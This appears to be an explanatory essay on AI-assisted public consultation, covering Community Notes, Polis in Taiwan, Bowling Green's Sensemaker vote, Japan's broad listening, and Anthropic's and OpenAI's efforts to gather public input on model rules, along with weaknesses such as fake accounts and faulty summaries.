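AI has increased the number of notes more than the speed at which they appear. As with software flaws, it produces candidates faster than people can check them. R Street found that raters took about six hours to reach a verdict on a note, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In Miller and colleagues' data, the median post was about three hours old when it reached even the fastest list that AI writers receive. Together these suggest a typical delay of around nine hours, which is better than 15 hours but still slow for a post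 that spreads in an afternoon.

The new arrangement also gives X more influence over which notes raters can choose from, because the company now writes most of the successful ones. As Miller and colleagues emphasize, users, not the platform or an AI, still make the final decision about which notes appear. X partly offsets this influence by publishing the Community Writer's code and the rating data.

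### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

vTaiwan, a process that brings citizens and officials together to discuss new laws, is the most famous user of Polis. Its first test, in August 2015, was about how to regulate Uber, according to The Computational Democracy Project. Nishio, in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, excerpts an account by Audrey Tang, who helped launch vTaiwan and later became a government minister. Participants first formed four opinion groups, which merged into two within days. One group wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, and the other preferred Uber to taxis in some situations.

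In a statement published by PDIS, Tang's office in the government, Tang later said that vTaiwan had "successfully resolved" issues around Uber. The consultation may have helped the government settle on its demands, but the dispute continued for years. According to a December 2016 commentary in the Taipei Times (2016), Uber was likely to lose many of its drivers under an amended law, and the transport ministry was demanding that the company accept regulation and pay for tax and insurance. The Taipei Times (2019) published another commentary that objected to an "Uber clause" and blamed the taxi industry's political influence.

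vTaiwan has since used Polis for a consultation on AI regulation, followed by a workshop. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that Polis identified five opinion groups. Since five is the most that Polis can report, the public may have been more divided than that.

Other governments have adopted the tool. Gelauff lists a Finnish national version, one for the UK's Department for Education and one for Hawaii's state planning office, all in use in 2025 or 2026. In Austria, more than 5,000 people took part in Polis consultations that fed into a national climate assembly in 2022.

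### Bowling Green's plan for 2050

Bowling Green, Kentucky, combined Polis with a language model. Warren County, which includes the city, expects rapid growth and wanted to know what residents hoped for over the next 25 years. PBS reported that Jigsaw, a technology group at Google, approached Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, with a new AI tool called Sensemaker. The online vote ran from February 14 to March 17, 2025, according to Apolitical.

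Nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini models, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarized where people agreed. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% support (*What Could BG Be?*). The vote was not binding, and the results went to groups of community leaders, who recommend projects for the county's future.

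Participants cast a million votes, but each voted on only about 130 ideas, or 3% of the total. They also chose whether to take part, which could bias the results in a way that more votes wouldn't correct. If supporters of the riverfront project were twice as likely to take part as opponents, 80% support in the vote would correspond to 67% support among residents.

Most published measures of success concern the process. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of surveyed residents believed the AI's report would lead to a better plan. Google sells the underlying AI, and residents' expectations can't show whether the plan is better. MIT Technology Review (2025) said the real test is whether the government acts on the results.

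Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organization, used the model nationally in a project called We the People, which invited about 2,500 Americans, five from every congressional district. The pollster Scott Rasmussen told PBS that his team chose participants at random and made sure the whole sample was representative. This removes most of the self-selection problem, although people can still decline an invitation.

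### Broad listening in Japan

In Japan, "broad listening" means using AI to collect, group and display large numbers of written opinions. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno popularized it when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and let the public edit his platform. His campaign accepted 87 changes, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026). One change, on public health, became national policy 19 months later, though the policy may have had other causes.

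Tang said in a talk published by SayIt that Anno lost, but that the winner brought him in as an adviser. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government then used AI to analyze 27,000 opinions while preparing its long-term strategy for 2050. Anno's party, Team Mirai, received about 9,700 suggestions on its first manifesto after it introduced a chatbot to collect them.

Tokyo's map shows each opinion as a dot and places similar opinions together. Unlike Polis, it doesn't measure agreement, so a large cluster about day care means many comments mentioned it, not that most people want more of it. The method is better for finding ideas and complaints that officials overlooked than for choosing among them.

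### Public input into the rules for AI models

AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. In the experiment, 1,002 American adults used Polis to propose and vote on principles. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

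Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfill, 275 statements remained. Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers built a public constitution from the statements with the highest group-informed consensus, those scoring about 0.72 or more. They trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's usual one. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness.

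The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection because, with two groups, a product of 0.72 requires at least 72% estimated agreement in each, so neither group could impose a principle on the other. But a minority of 50 people spread across both groups could not have blocked a principle.

A second weakness is that Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how well models trained this way follow specific principles. The experiment had little practical influence. Anthropic reported in 2024 adding one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

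In 2023, OpenAI's grant program Democratic Inputs to AI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later study that OpenAI ran itself, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

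OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposals. After an internal review, it adopted several and rejected or postponed others. It acknowledged that it hadn't shown the final proposals to the participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. Both companies treated public input as advice and made the final decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of feedback.

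### Fake accounts and faulty summaries

Most of these tools are easy to take part in, and therefore easy to cheat. Polis normally recognizes people by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes the cookie can vote again. Bridging may help a cheater, because it gives small groups so much influence. In the example with groups of 90 and 10, suppose someone creates 20 fake voters who all reject statement B, and the software places them in the smaller group. Overall support for B falls only from 80% to 67%, but its score falls from 0.60 to 0.22.

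Community Notes is better protected because contributors need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. But Mohammadi and colleagues describe simulations in which a small share of biased raters kept helpful notes from appearing. Comment analysis is more vulnerable because a language model can write a thousand different versions of one complaint. When Nishio introduced a Japanese tool for broad listening in *public information AI*, its defense against mass submissions was only planned.

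AI summaries can also distort what real participants said, especially minority opinions. OpenAI had a model propose changes to its rules automatically and found that the model missed nuances a researcher caught, such as how people wanted it to respond to an indirect hint of suicide. A summary of votes is easier to check than a summary of comments, because anyone with the data can recount the votes. Polis lets organizers publish the votes, which allowed Gelauff to examine the groups.

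Organizers can shape the result without any AI. In the consultations Gelauff studied, organizers rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. Many of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or off topic, but participants get no notice when theirs are rejected.

### From agreement to decisions

Community Notes has the strongest link between agreement and action, because X displays a note automatically once it qualifies. This also lets researchers measure its effects well. But displaying a note is a small decision that requires nobody to spend money or give up power. In Taiwan and Kentucky, officials could accept or ignore the results, so it is hard to tell whether a consultation changed a policy or supported one they already preferred.

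The laboratory studies of AI mediators measured how much people's views changed, while the civic projects mainly counted participants and votes. The projects therefore add good evidence that bridging works with very large numbers of people, but little that it brings opponents closer together.

A government could make the link to decisions clearer by committing in advance to a specific response. For example, a county could promise a public council vote on the ten statements with the highest group-informed consensus, and a written reason for each one it rejects. Residents would then know what their votes could achieve, and researchers could count how many statements became policy. The promise would also give people more reason to create fake accounts, so the county would first have to check who is voting.
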